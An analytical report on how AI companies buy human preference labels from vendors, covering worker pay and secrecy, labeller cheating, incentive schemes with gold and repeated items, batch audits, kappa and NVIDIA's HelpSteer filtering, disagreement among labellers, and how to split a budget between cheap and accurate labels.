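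In November 2025 Mercor ended a project for Meta on which roughly 5,000 people were tagging Instagram videos for $21 an hour. It invited them to a new project, Nova, which paid $16 an hour for the same work. The new chat had no help or support channel, and the workers found no team leaders. Some people will leave after a 24 per cent pay cut, most likely those with better offers elsewhere.

Mercor told Dzieza that project-based contract work can pause or end at any time as clients' needs change, and that many complaints came from people who had expected a full-time job. This describes the contracts fairly but does not address the complaints about shrinking time limits. A senior employee at another large data company said that laboratories give vendors little warning either, sometimes because the laboratories are still working out what data they need.

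Secrecy removes another reason to do good work. Labellers usually can't say whose model they trained or what they did for it, so a year of careful work does little for their reputation with the next vendor. Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the industry since the mid-2010s, told Dzieza that the secrecy helps laboratories keep prices down.

Other workers are paid well. A school social worker in Florida earns as much from 20 hours a week with Mercor as from 40 in her main job, according to El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei*. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that Mercor has offered dermatologists up to $250 an hour. The company pays its 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $133 a day each, but an hourly wage can't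 be calculated without the hours worked.

### Spam and text written by other models

The most direct report of bad data concerns Scale AI's work for Google. Futurism relays an investigation by the business magazine Inc. (2025), which obtained internal documents about a programme called "Bulba Experts" that Scale was supposed to staff with authorities in relevant fields. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded the programme with gibberish, false information and GPT-generated reasoning, all described in the documents as spam, and many of the spammers were still paid.

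These documents are stronger evidence than workers' recollections because they come from inside the firm and describe the actual submissions. But they cover only one programme, and Scale may have removed spam before delivering the work to Google. Estimating the quality of what Google bought would require the number of submissions, the share that was spam and the share that Scale removed before delivery.

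Dzieza and bianet interviewed workers who were willing to talk, mostly under pseudonyms, and did not examine their labels. The accounts agree closely enough to make it likely that time limits shrink on many projects and that some workers respond by cheating or working unpaid. They don't show how often this happens or whether reviewers catch the cheating.

Some crowd workers use language models as a shortcut. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) asked 44 Mechanical Turk workers to summarise abstracts of medical papers and estimated that 33 to 46 per cent used a language model. They based the estimate on a classifier trained to recognise ChatGPT's summaries and on records of keystrokes and pasting. In a later experiment, Veselovsky and colleagues put the share at around 30 per cent when workers had no instructions about using models. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder to do so,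 for example by disabling copy and paste, cut that share by about half.

Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) surveyed people on a platform that recruits research participants, and 34 per cent said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended questions, a figure that depends on people admitting it. None of these studies covered vetted experts working for a vendor, who earn more per task and are monitored more closely. Mercor's spokeswoman told Mint that its tracking software guards against AI use and that the company had caught some contractors using it, but did not say what share.

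The studies also cover only writing tasks. A labeller who only chooses between two answers can ask a chatbot which is better, and this leaves no text for a classifier to examine.

### Paying for effort that nobody can see

Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The buyer (the principal) wants careful work, but the labeller (the agent) decides how careful to be and has to put in the time and concentration. The buyer sees only a sample of the labels, not the care that went into them, so pay has to depend on the sample.

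Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, represent care by a number, η, between 0 and 1. It is the share of comparisons that the labeller really considers. On the rest, the labeller chooses at random. This is hard to detect, because careful people also disagree about which answer is better. If an expert relabels some items, the expected agreement rate is:

agreement = (1 + c × η) / 2

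Here c measures how clear the comparisons are. If 90 per cent of careful people, experts included, would choose the same answer, c is 4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.64. If only 60 per cent would, c is 0.04, and checking a labeller's choices against an expert's gives almost no information about how careful the labeller was.

Liu, Wang and colleagues propose instead giving the same labeller some items twice. Someone who considers an item properly will usually choose the same answer again, even if others would disagree. Suppose a careful labeller repeats the answer 95 per cent of the time. The table shows the expected agreement for a labeller who is always careful and for one who is careful on 80 per cent of items. The last column gives the number of checks needed to tell the two apart with a 5 per cent chance of error in each direction.

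| Check | Always careful | Careful on 80% | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, clear comparisons (90/10) | 82% | 75.6% | About 440 |
| Expert, close comparisons (60/40) | 52% | 51.6% | About 169,000 |
| Same labeller, repeated items | 95% | 86% | About 110 |

Liu, Wang and colleagues calculate that experts would need to check 100 to 500 items per labeller to reduce the error to a reasonable level on three of the four real preference datasets they examined. This figure is optimistic because it assumes the checker knows the true split of opinion on every item. If each labeller makes 1,000 comparisons a week, a buyer who can afford to check several hundred of them might as well have the experts do the labelling.

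Repeated items can miss careless labellers who don't choose at random. Someone who always picks the longer answer will pass every repeat with almost no effort, and someone who pastes both answers into a chatbot will probably do well too.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, study a base wage plus a bonus for passing a test on gold questions. They assume that labellers dislike risk, that each further increase in care is harder for them than the last, and that each improvement in quality is worth less to the buyer than the one before. The labeller weighs pay against effort, and the buyer weighs the value of the data against pay. A careful labeller can still fail the test by bad luck, so the buyer must offer more to make up for that risk. If labellers didn't mind risk, a single gold question would in theory be enough.

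In an invented example, the bonus is $100 and the pass mark is 90 per cent. A labeller who considers a gold question always gets it right, and one who guesses is right half the time.

| Share of items done carefully | Chance of passing, 50 gold questions | Chance of passing, 500 gold questions |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 96% | Over 99% |
| 85% | 83% | 98% |
| 80% | 62% | 54% |

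If the test has 50 questions, a labeller who guesses on a tenth of the items loses less than $4 of expected bonus. If it has 500, the labeller can guess on 15 per cent and lose only about $2. A longer test makes it safer to work just above the pass mark, so the buyer has to raise the mark as well.

An ordinary statistical test doesn't account for labellers adjusting their effort. If effort were fixed, the uncertainty about who gets the bonus would shrink exponentially as the number of questions, n, grew. Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that when labellers adjust their effort, the uncertainty shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n). The buyer's loss, compared with an ideal case in which the buyer can see effort, shrinks at the same rate. Going from 100 questions to 400 cuts this loss by a little more than half.

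Liu, Wang and colleagues find that pay which rises steadily with the score works better when there are many checks. The loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so four times as many checks cut it to a quarter, and no other form of contract improves on that rate. Every mistake lowers the labeller's pay, so there is no pass mark to aim just above. However, these rates apply to large numbers of checks and don't determine which scheme is better for a buyer who can afford only thirty.

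The gold questions also have to be hard to spot. In an experiment with 90 people on Prolific, Liu, Cai and colleagues compared gold questions that looked like ordinary comparisons with obvious ones that told people which option to select. With the disguised questions, there was a larger difference in accuracy on ordinary items between people who got every gold question right and people who missed at least one. Disguised questions therefore help a buyer decide whom to reward, but the experiment didn't compare a bonus with no bonus, so it gives little idea of how much more careful a bonus would make people.

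### When a vendor stands in the middle

In both papers an AI company pays each labeller directly and checks that person's work. A laboratory that buys from a managed vendor usually does neither. Suppose it checks 500 comparisons from a batch of 5,000 made by 100 people. That is enough to judge the batch, but it covers only five comparisons per person on average. A labeller who guesses on half of their 50 comparisons adds about a dozen wrong labels to the 5,000, too few to noticeably change the result of the check.

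The vendor is better placed to run either scheme, because it knows who made each label and can follow people for months. But it also makes choices the laboratory can't see, such as how much to spend on training and review, and it profits most from a batch that barely passes. A laboratory that pays extra for quality can't be sure any of the money reaches the labellers. For instance, OpenAI paid Sama by the hour, and Sama decided on the bonuses.

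People who worked for GlobalLogic through staffing agencies earned about two-thirds as much as their colleagues after the agencies took their cut, according to The Nation (2025). The Alphabet Workers Union has also alleged that GlobalLogic barred staff from discussing pay and fired someone for starting such conversations (Fortune, 2025). If that is true, labellers would struggle to find out what their work was worth to the firms above them.

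Vendors often rely on the threat of removal instead of a bonus. The threat works only if labellers expect the job to last. Suppose staying on a project is worth $600 a week to a labeller, and being careful on 90 per cent of items rather than 80 raises the chance of passing a review from 62 to 96 per cent. The extra care is worth about $2,000 to the labeller if the project has ten weeks left, but only about $400 if it will probably stop in two. If the vendor removes people at random, the extra care is worth nothing. A laboratory that keeps pausing its orders therefore weakens the incentive its vendor depends on.

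Time limits can cancel out a bonus. Both papers treat care as the labeller's choice, but under a ten-minute limit, a careful labeller works five minutes unpaid on a comparison that needs fifteen. At $15 an hour, that is $1.25 per comparison, or $250 a week for 200 comparisons, which a $100 bonus would not cover. The buyer could get more careful work by paying for the extra five minutes than by adding gold questions.

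## Checking delivered data and deciding what to accept

A laboratory can't watch labellers work, so it has to judge a batch by testing the labels. Suppose a vendor delivers 5,000 comparisons. Software first removes plainly faulty items, such as duplicates, missing ratings and comparisons of two long answers that a labeller finished in eight seconds. These filters can run on every item, but they can't detect whether a labeller picked the better answer. Reviewers at the vendor then check some or all of the labels, and the laboratory's team audits a sample. The laboratory may also train a small model on the batch before deciding whether to accept the batch, send it back or refuse it.

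*HelpSteer* (2023) describes the checks on a dataset that NVIDIA bought from Scale AI. Scale gave each annotation at least two human reviews as well as automated checks, and NVIDIA then ran its own check. Public descriptions rarely include the buyer's terms for accepting a batch, but one academic project published them.

### The three-party check in Safe RLHF

For *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues trained a chatbot at Peking University to be both helpful and harmless. They bought the labels from a local firm rather than through Mechanical Turk or Upwork because they wanted a legal agreement and face-to-face meetings. About 200 people applied, and they kept the 70 who matched at least 90 per cent of the researchers' answer key.

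When a labeller finished a batch, the vendor's quality team reviewed it against the researchers' standards. The researchers then checked at least 10 per cent of the items and accepted the batch if they agreed with at least 90 per cent of those labels. Two researchers had to approve a rejection, which partly protected the vendor from one researcher's taste. The quality team also collected labellers' questions and raised them with the researchers in frequent, sometimes daily, meetings.

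Dai and colleagues did not demand complete agreement. They considered it unrealistic and too expensive, and thought it might add their own biases to the data.

Whether a batch passed depended partly on what the labellers were asked. They normally ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. When the researchers asked for a single overall preference instead, agreement between researchers and labellers fell from at least 90 per cent to below 80 per cent, so a typical batch would have failed. Labellers also agreed less with one another, on 62 per cent of items compared with 69 per cent for helpfulness and 67 per cent for safety. A buyer who saw only the failed audits might have blamed the vendor for a problem caused by the design of the question.

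If two labellers each match a researcher on 90 per cent of the same two-way choices, they must agree with each other on at least 80 per cent. The labellers in Safe RLHF agreed on less than 70 per cent, so the audit must have measured something else. Dai and colleagues call its result an "approval rate", which suggests that the researchers passed any label they found reasonable. The vendor's reviewers may also have corrected labels before the audit.

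A contract should therefore state whether the auditor sees the existing label before judging an item. An auditor who sees it first tends to accept it, but one who chooses without seeing it will count honest differences of opinion as errors. OpenAI's summarisation researchers agreed with each other on 73 per cent of ordinary comparisons, so they would probably have failed a blind audit that required 90 per cent agreement.

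### What an audit can settle

Suppose the contract allows errors in up to 10 per cent of labels, and the buyer finds 8 in a random sample of 100. The 95 per cent interval, which is roughly the range of true error rates compatible with that result, runs from about 4 to 15 per cent. Since the limit lies inside the interval, the buyer can't tell whether the batch meets it. If the buyer found 80 errors in 1,000 items, the interval would be about 6.5 to 9.8 per cent, and the batch would meet the limit, but at five minutes an item that audit would take 83 hours.

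A contract can instead set a rule for the sample, as Safe RLHF did. The table shows how often large batches of different quality would pass if the buyer accepts up to 10 per cent errors in a random sample.

| True error rate | Chance of passing, 100 items | Chance of passing, 500 items |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | Over 99% |
| 8% | 82% | 95% |
| 10% | 58% | 54% |
| 12% | 33% | 9% |
| 15% | 10% | Under 1% |

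A batch with 12 per cent errors passes the smaller audit a third of the time. A vendor that resubmitted it unchanged after each rejection would have a 70 per cent chance of having it accepted within three attempts. The buyer should therefore ask what the vendor has redone and, if it has redone nothing, count the errors from earlier audits.

The sample also has to be random. In Safe RLHF, labellers ranked three to six answers to each prompt, and six answers produce 15 pairs. A hundred pairs from seven prompts contain much less information about the batch than a hundred pairs from a hundred prompts, because a labeller who misreads one prompt may get many of its pairs wrong.

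Correcting only the errors found in an audit changes very little. If 8 per cent of a batch of 5,000 comparisons are wrong, an audit of 500 will find about 40 of the 400 errors, and fixing them leaves 360. The audit is more useful for working out where the errors are. If 30 of the 40 concern code, the vendor can redo the code comparisons and the buyer can accept the rest. If the errors are spread across every subject and labeller, either the vendor has to redo the whole batch or the buyer should reject it.

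### Training a model on the batch

Buyers can audit labels for compliance with the instructions and use a trial training run to test whether the labels improve a model. Kohlenberg, Horns and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Predict Usage Options of Product Reviews with LLM-Generated Labels*, used such runs to compare two vendors. The task was to extract the uses customers had found for a product from their Amazon reviews. One e-reader review, for example, mentions keeping in touch when away from home and doing research.

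Both vendors labelled the same 2,000 reviews, and seven of the researchers split those reviews among themselves and labelled them too. The team trained a copy of the same small model on each set of labels and tested each copy on 2,000 other reviews. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model trained on the researchers' labels scored 0.598, and those trained on the vendors' labels scored 0.296 and 0.179.

Simply counting the reviews in which each group found a use would have revealed part of the problem, since the researchers found one in about 30 per cent of reviews and the vendors in only 24 and 18 per cent. The researchers also labelled the test reviews, so the test favours labels that follow their interpretation of the task. That is reasonable for a buyer with its own standard, but it makes the result a poor measure of the vendors' general ability. The experiment used a small model and an extraction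 task, so the gap might be quite different for comparisons of a chatbot's answers.

A poor result from a trial training run is a weak basis for refusing payment, because the buyer's training code, prompts or instructions may be the cause. In their work on monitoring labellers, Liu and colleagues give the difficulty of tracing a model's performance back to data quality as a reason to assess labellers directly. A disappointing run is a good reason to audit the batch more closely, but the buyer should decide whether to pay based on the audit.

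### What kappa adds to an agreement rate

If the buyer has no answer key, it can compare labellers with one another. A plain agreement rate is misleading when one label is much more common than the other, because labellers will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means labellers agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. Suppose two labellers agree on 74 per cent of items. If each chooses A half the time, they would agree on 50 per cent by chance, and kappa is 0.24 / 0.50, or 0.48. If each chooses A 80 per cent of the time, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 per cent, and kappa is 0.06 / 0.32, or about 0.19. In the second case, when one labeller chooses B, the other also chooses B only 35 per cent of the time.

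For comparisons, software can shuffle the order of the answers so that A and B win about equally often. Kappa then adds no information beyond the agreement rate. Kappa matters more for labels such as "safe" and "unsafe" when most answers are safe.

A weighted form of kappa suits rating scales because it penalises large disagreements more than small ones. With the quadratic weights that NVIDIA uses, a gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one. In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), labellers rated answers from 0 to 4 on five qualities. Weighted kappa in the finished dataset was 0.79 for helpfulness but 0.43 for coherence. Coherence ratings averaged 3.64 and varied little, so two labellers would often be close by chance, which kappa discounts. They could be within a point of each other on every answer and still have a low kappa.

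### How NVIDIA reached high agreement

NVIDIA paid for one labeller per answer for the first HelpSteer dataset and at least three for HelpSteer2, adding two more if the first three labellers' helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points. HelpSteer2 averaged 3.41 labellers per answer. About 1,000 people in the United States did the work through Scale AI. They rated the two answers to a prompt one after the other, which made consistent scoring easier.

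During the work, NVIDIA and Scale clarified hard cases, such as how to rate helpfulness when the prompt is unclear. Scale reviewed every annotation at least twice and removed those from people whom it didn't trust or who consistently disagreed with others. NVIDIA kept only the three ratings closest to one another for each item. Finally, it dropped the roughly 10 per cent of items on which the remaining helpfulness ratings were more than two points apart. In total, the two companies excluded about half of the annotations, leaving 10,681 prompts with two rated answers each.

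Weighted kappa for helpfulness was 0.465 at first, 0.706 after these improvements and 0.791 after the last filter. The clearer guidance probably helped, but keeping only the most similar labels also raises agreement by itself. If five people choose between two answers by tossing coins, at least three will always make the same choice. A buyer who keeps the three most similar labels will then get a kappa of 1, which means perfect agreement, even though nobody read the answers.

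*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger collection of 40,476 comparisons. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions took part, and three to five of them labelled each item. Scale supplied labellers for general, scientific and coding prompts, and the vendor Translated supplied them for other languages. Labellers used a six-point scale, from one answer being much better to the other being much better, with no option for a tie. They justified each choice in a sentence or two, and could search the internet but not use language models.

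NVIDIA removed any item where a labeller had marked both answers invalid. It again kept the three most similar ratings, and dropped the item if these were more than two points apart. On this scale, any five ratings include three that favour the same answer, and those three are never more than two points apart. An item with five ratings would therefore always pass this second check, even if the labellers had chosen at random. Weighted kappa in the finished dataset was 0.89, but this covers only the ratings NVIDIA kept, so it can't be compared with a vendor's unfiltered figure.

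The two vendors' labellers also used the rating scale differently. Scale's labellers often strongly preferred one answer, while Translated's more often preferred one only slightly. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale may have trained its labellers to give stronger judgements, or that Translated's multilingual prompts were easier and the models' answers to them closer in quality.

Kappa depends partly on how often labellers use the ends of the scale. Using them more spreads the ratings out, which increases the disagreement expected by chance and so raises kappa for the same actual disagreement. Kappa was 0.896 for Scale's general prompts and 0.857 for Translated's multilingual ones, but a rough calculation from the published spread of scores suggests that Translated's labellers were no further apart in points than Scale's. A buyer who chose between the vendors by kappa might only be rewarding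 the one whose labellers gave stronger ratings.

### What gold questions miss

Gold questions test labellers against an accepted answer, so labellers who share a mistake can't pass by agreeing with one another. But a question needs a clear answer to serve as a test, and clear questions tend to be easy. Suppose 70 per cent of a batch is clear, and labellers get 95 per cent of that part right but only 65 per cent of the hard remainder. Their true accuracy is 86 per cent, but they will score 95 per cent on gold questions taken from the clear items.

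A test can also reward a shortcut. If the longer answer is correct in 80 per cent of the gold questions, someone who always picks the longer one scores 80 per cent without reading either. Two people who use this shortcut will also always agree with each other. In their study of gold questions, Liu and colleagues use a reward model to help construct the set. This should save experts' time, but if the reward model favours long answers, the test may too. A buyer can reduce the risk by making sure the shorter answer is correct as often as the longer one.

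Some tasks have no right answer. If the buyer writes a gold question that asks which of two poems is better, and marks its own favourite as correct, the question tests whether labellers can guess the buyer's taste.

*Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes a check that needs no answer key. It is designed for chatbot users who choose between two answers during a conversation, where the operator can't add gold questions or ask for the same choice again. The operator takes one answer from a stronger model and the other from a weaker one. If careful users prefer the stronger model 70 per cent of the time, a user who picks it only 52 per cent of the time over many choices is probably choosing almost at random.

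To use this method, the operator must know how often careful people prefer the stronger model. A user who picks it 60 per cent of the time might be attentive every time when the difference in quality is modest, or attentive only a fifth of the time when the difference is obvious. A careful user who likes the weaker model's style will also look careless.

### Disagreement as error or information

NVIDIA's filters remove disagreement on the assumption that much of it is noise, although Wang and colleagues acknowledge in the HelpSteer2 paper that some reflects personal preference. Several of them later helped study the disagreement that the filters had removed. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual HelpSteer2 ratings together with MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 comparisons with four labellers each.

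Labellers preferred different answers on 24 per cent of pairs in HelpSteer2 and 39 per cent in MultiPref, not counting as splits the pairs on which everyone had chosen a tie or only a slight preference. Weighted kappa for the preferences was only 0.389 in HelpSteer2 without NVIDIA's filters, and 0.268 in MultiPref.

The researchers then read samples of the split cases and recorded likely causes. A case could have more than one.

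| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Factual or other errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

One prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. The first answer listed factors to consider in 356 words, and the second said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Two labellers who disagree about these answers may both have read them carefully.

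Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than labellers' mistakes. Their estimates of how often each cause occurs are rough, because the researchers read samples of only 50 to 100 cases from each dataset and often disagreed with each other about the causes (kappa was just under 0.6). If the instructions had asked for short answers to simple questions, choosing the 356-word answer would have been an error.

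Taking the majority choice removes disagreement between labellers from the reward model's training data. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models favoured one answer about as strongly when labellers were divided as when they agreed. Training on every individual label instead of the majority did not solve the problem, so a buyer who pays for several opinions can't assume that an ordinary reward model will learn how divided people are.

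Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest that some labels may not express a preference at all. One person rated a chatbot's reply of "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another gave a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor a harm rating of 100, and gave a differently worded request for the same thing a 0. Across three pairs of prompts that a researcher judged equivalent, 16.7 per cent of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points.

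Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent labellers flipped the majority judgement of harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts in PluriHarms, a dataset in which about 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in random groups of the same person's ratings, and treated people below the median ratio as consistent. These people rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the others did.

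To imitate the small panels that developers often use, the study repeatedly drew five people per prompt and took the majority view, with 50 as the boundary for harm. An appendix reports that, compared with panels drawn from everyone, the majority changed for 17 prompts when panels included only consistent people and for 11 when they included only inconsistent people. It is unclear how these counts produce the figure of 18.6 per cent. If the percentage combines them, there were about 150 prompts, and filtering out the inconsistent people changed only about 11 per cent of the results.

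The measure of consistency is also questionable, because prompts on one theme can differ greatly in severity. Suppose one person rates a mild prompt about animal cruelty 20 and a graphic one 90, and does the same for mild and severe breaches of privacy. This person's ratings vary as much within each theme as overall, so the ratio is about 1. Someone who rates everything about animals 90 and everything about privacy 20 has a ratio of 0. The filter would keep the second person, although the first makes finer distinctions. Filtering by this ratio would also have made the standard of harm stricter, and a buyer shouldn't leave that policy decision to a quality check.

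Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone doesn't explain the inconsistencies, because they persist among people who pass attention checks. They acknowledge that they don't yet know whether filtering by their measure improves a reward model. The repeated ratings are more convincing evidence than the 18.6 per cent. If someone rates the same greeting 10 and then 100, neither rating is much use for training, whatever the reason for the difference.

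Repeated items also help tell apart the two explanations of disagreement. If two labellers disagree about the necklace answers and each makes the same choice a week later, they probably have different tastes or interpret the instructions differently. If both change their minds, their original disagreement contained little information. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each labeller's items, with at least 20 other items in between. At 50 cents per annotation, repeating 5 per cent would add $250 to a $5,000 order.

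One recommendation is to give each labeller at least 15 to 20 repeated items, but that is only enough to detect very erratic labellers. A labeller who makes the same choice on 17 of 20 repeated items could have a true consistency rate anywhere from about 64 to 95 per cent.

### Paying for agreement

Suppose a contract pays a bonus if labellers agree on at least 80 per cent of delivered items. In a batch where 70 per cent of comparisons are clear and 30 per cent are close, labellers agree on 90 per cent of the clear ones and 55 per cent of the close ones. The overall rate is 79.5 per cent, so the vendor just misses the bonus. If it drops a third of the close comparisons as "low quality", the rate rises to 82 per cent, though no label has improved. The vendor could also raise the rate by choosing easier prompts, keeping only the most similar labels or teaching its labellers the same shortcut.

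A buyer who wants to use agreement in a contract should measure it on a random sample of items that it draws itself, before the vendor filters anything. The vendor should count the items that labellers skipped and report how many labels it removed and why. If agreement falls, the buyer and vendor should read the disputed items before anyone loses pay, because the fault may lie in the question, as it did when Safe RLHF asked for one overall preference.

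The terms also need to fit the task. When labellers check facts or apply a settled policy, the buyer can set an error limit in the contract and pay for the batch if it passes a blind audit. When they compare poems or conversational styles, the buyer should pay for independent choices by the kinds of people it specified, repeat some items to check that they are working carefully, and offer no bonus for agreement.

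The contract should require the vendor to deliver every individual label, including those it filtered out. NVIDIA's original HelpSteer2 release left out items on which annotators strongly disagreed, and Zhang and colleagues could study them only because the individual ratings still existed.

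## Spending a budget on better labels or on more labels

A buyer who can tell a good batch of labels from a bad one still has to decide how much to spend on quality. Money spent on better-paid labellers, stricter reviews and second opinions could have bought more labelled items instead. The right split depends on what the buyer means by quality, and people use the word for at least four things.

| Meaning of "quality" | How it goes wrong | Whether more volume helps |
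|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | A tired labeller picks the worse answer | Yes, if the errors are random |
| Good answers | A labeller writes a dull demonstration | No, because the model learns to write dull answers |
| Varied prompts | Half the prompts ask for marketing emails | Only if the extra prompts ask for something else |
| Expert labellers | Someone without medical training judges a diagnosis | Rarely, because non-experts tend to share the same mistakes |

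A buyer can calculate a rate of exchange with volume only for the accuracy of labels, and even then only for random errors.

### What random errors cost

Suppose careful labellers would choose answer A over answer B 55 per cent of the time. If each choice of A counts as +1 and each choice of B as -1, their choices average 0.10. Now suppose the buyer's labellers make the opposite choice by mistake on a random fraction, e, of items. The average shrinks to 0.10 × (1 - 2e), which is 0.05 if e is 0.25. Individual choices are still +1 or -1, so they scatter about as widely as before. The uncertainty in an average falls only with the square root of the number of labels, so the buyer needs four times as many labels to detect a difference half as large. More generally:

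useful signal per label ≈ (1 - 2e)²

| Share of labels wrong | Signal per label | Labels needed to match one clean label |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| 15% | 0.49 | 2 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 4 |
| 40% | 0.04 | 25 |
| 45% | 0.01 | 100 |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough |

The approximation works best for close comparisons. Random errors increase the number of labels needed by more when the comparison is clear. If careful labellers would choose A 90 per cent of the time, a buyer whose labels have a 25 per cent error rate needs about nine times as many to measure the gap between the two scores as precisely as without those errors.

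A buyer can also reduce errors by having three people label each item independently and taking the majority choice. The majority is wrong if all three people make a mistake or exactly two do:

e³ + 3e²(1 - e) = 0.156, for e = 0.25

Tripling the labels per item less than doubles the signal per item, from 0.25 to about 0.47, so the buyer would do better to label new items if new items were free. But someone has to write each new prompt and generate answers to it. If producing an item costs as much as c labels, one label per item gives a signal of 0.25 for a cost of c + 1, and three give 0.47 for a cost of c + 3. The two are equally good value when c is about 1.25. The table shows what $30,000 buys if a label costs $10.

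| Cost of producing an item | One label per item | Three labels per item |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | Equivalent to 500 clean labels | 405 |
| $12.50 | 333 | 333 |
| $40 | 150 | 203 |

Triple labelling therefore suits prompts that a specialist spent an hour writing, but not prompts that the buyer can take from its chat logs.

The buyer can get the same majority choice for less by asking for two labels and adding a third only if they differ. At a 25 per cent error rate, two labellers differ on 37.5 per cent of items, so each item needs 2.375 labels on average, and the break-even value of c falls to about 0.54. NVIDIA did something similar for HelpSteer2.

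The individual votes are also worth keeping. When three labellers split two to one, the majority is wrong 25 per cent of the time, as often as a single labeller, but a unanimous label is wrong less than 4 per cent of the time. Giving unanimous items more weight in training raises the average signal per item from 0.47 to about 0.52 at no extra cost.

Spending more on each label can work as well as buying more labels. If better pay or a longer time limit cuts the error rate from 25 to 15 per cent, the signal per label almost doubles, so the buyer can pay nearly twice as much per label and still get the same total signal from the budget.

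### An experiment with deliberate errors

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured the effect of labelling errors by adding them on purpose. They used a reward model with 11 billion parameters to compare answers from a smaller language model, and treated the reward model's choices as correct. They then introduced errors into between 5 and 50 per cent of those choices, trained the smaller model on the altered data, and measured how often the reward model preferred the smaller model's new answers to its old ones. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and replying in a dialogue.

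When the error rate was below 30 per cent, raising it by 10 percentage points lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40 per cent, the same increase could lower the win rate by 20 to 30 points. The model still improved when 45 per cent of the labels were wrong, and got worse only at 50 per cent, when the labels were no better than random.

The improvement at 45 per cent is less surprising given the amount of data. The summarisation training set had about 93,000 posts, and Gao and colleagues made four pairs for each prompt. If they used the whole set, they had roughly 370,000 comparisons, and 1 per cent of that signal is still equivalent to about 3,700 clean labels. They did not increase the number of comparisons along with the error rate, so the experiment doesn't test whether four times as many labels would make up for a 25 per cent error rate.

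Gao and colleagues also tried discarding pairs that the judge scored as nearly equal. When most of the errors were on such pairs, this improved the model even though it removed more than half of the data. It did not help against random errors, which are just as common on clear pairs, and discarding almost all the pairs made the model worse. A real buyer has no perfect judge to pick out the close pairs, and labellers' confidence ratings were a poor substitute in OpenAI's summarisation project.

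### Errors that labellers share

Majority votes and extra volume work because independent mistakes cancel out, so they fail when labellers make the same mistake. Suppose 60 per cent of labellers choose the longer answer on pairs where the shorter one is better. A majority vote among three labellers will be wrong about 65 per cent of the time, and a vote among eleven about 75 per cent.

Labelling new items doesn't correct labellers' preference for longer answers. If they prefer the longer answer in 60 per cent of 25 pairs, the result could easily be chance. With 2,500 pairs, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 58 to 62 per cent, and the reward model reliably learns to score longer answers higher.

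The main argument for paying experts is that one accurate label can replace many noisy ones. If non-specialists are wrong on 45 per cent of medical comparisons and doctors on 15 per cent, one doctor's label carries as much signal as 49 from non-specialists, so doctors would be better value even at ten times the price. This assumes that the non-specialists' errors are random. If they prefer confident but mistaken answers more than half the time, additional labels will train the reward model to favour those answers more strongly.

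Labels that are usually wrong can still be useful if the buyer can identify and reverse them. Under the formula, labels that are wrong 90 per cent of the time give as much signal, once reversed, as labels that are wrong 10 per cent of the time. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), Liu, Zeng and colleagues at the Chinese company Skywork AI gathered 40 million comparisons from public datasets and discarded 14 million after checks by people, language models and reward models. When they reversed the labels on some of the discarded pairs and added those pairs to the training data, their best reward model's average score on seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6.

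### Dividing a budget between cheap and accurate labels

In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) looked for the best mix of accurate and cheap labels. They assumed that an accurate label cost $1 and that a cheap one, produced by a small language model, cost 10 cents. The questions had right answers and covered science, reading comprehension and everyday reasoning. They trained a larger model, Llama 3 8B, on the cheap labels first and then on the accurate ones.

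| Budget | Best accuracy | Cheap labels as a share of all labels | Cheap labels as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% | About 47% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% | About 4% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% | 0% |

If the errors in the cheap labels were random, the best choice would not depend on the budget in this way. Ten cheap labels would carry more signal than one accurate label as long as fewer than about 34 per cent of the cheap labels were wrong, whether the buyer had $17 or $4,097. But a small model is likely to make the same mistakes on similar questions, and a larger model trained on enough of its labels will start to learn those mistakes. Mallen and Belrose explain the pattern in terms of diminishing returns. Once the larger model has learned most of what it can from the cheap labels, another dollar is better spent on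 accurate ones.

They also tried spending the money for accurate labels on the questions the model was least sure about after the first stage. With $257, this raised accuracy from 77 to 79 per cent, a gain about as large as the variation between runs. Under a vendor contract, the experts would have to wait until the first stage of training ended, which is awkward if the buyer has booked them months ahead.

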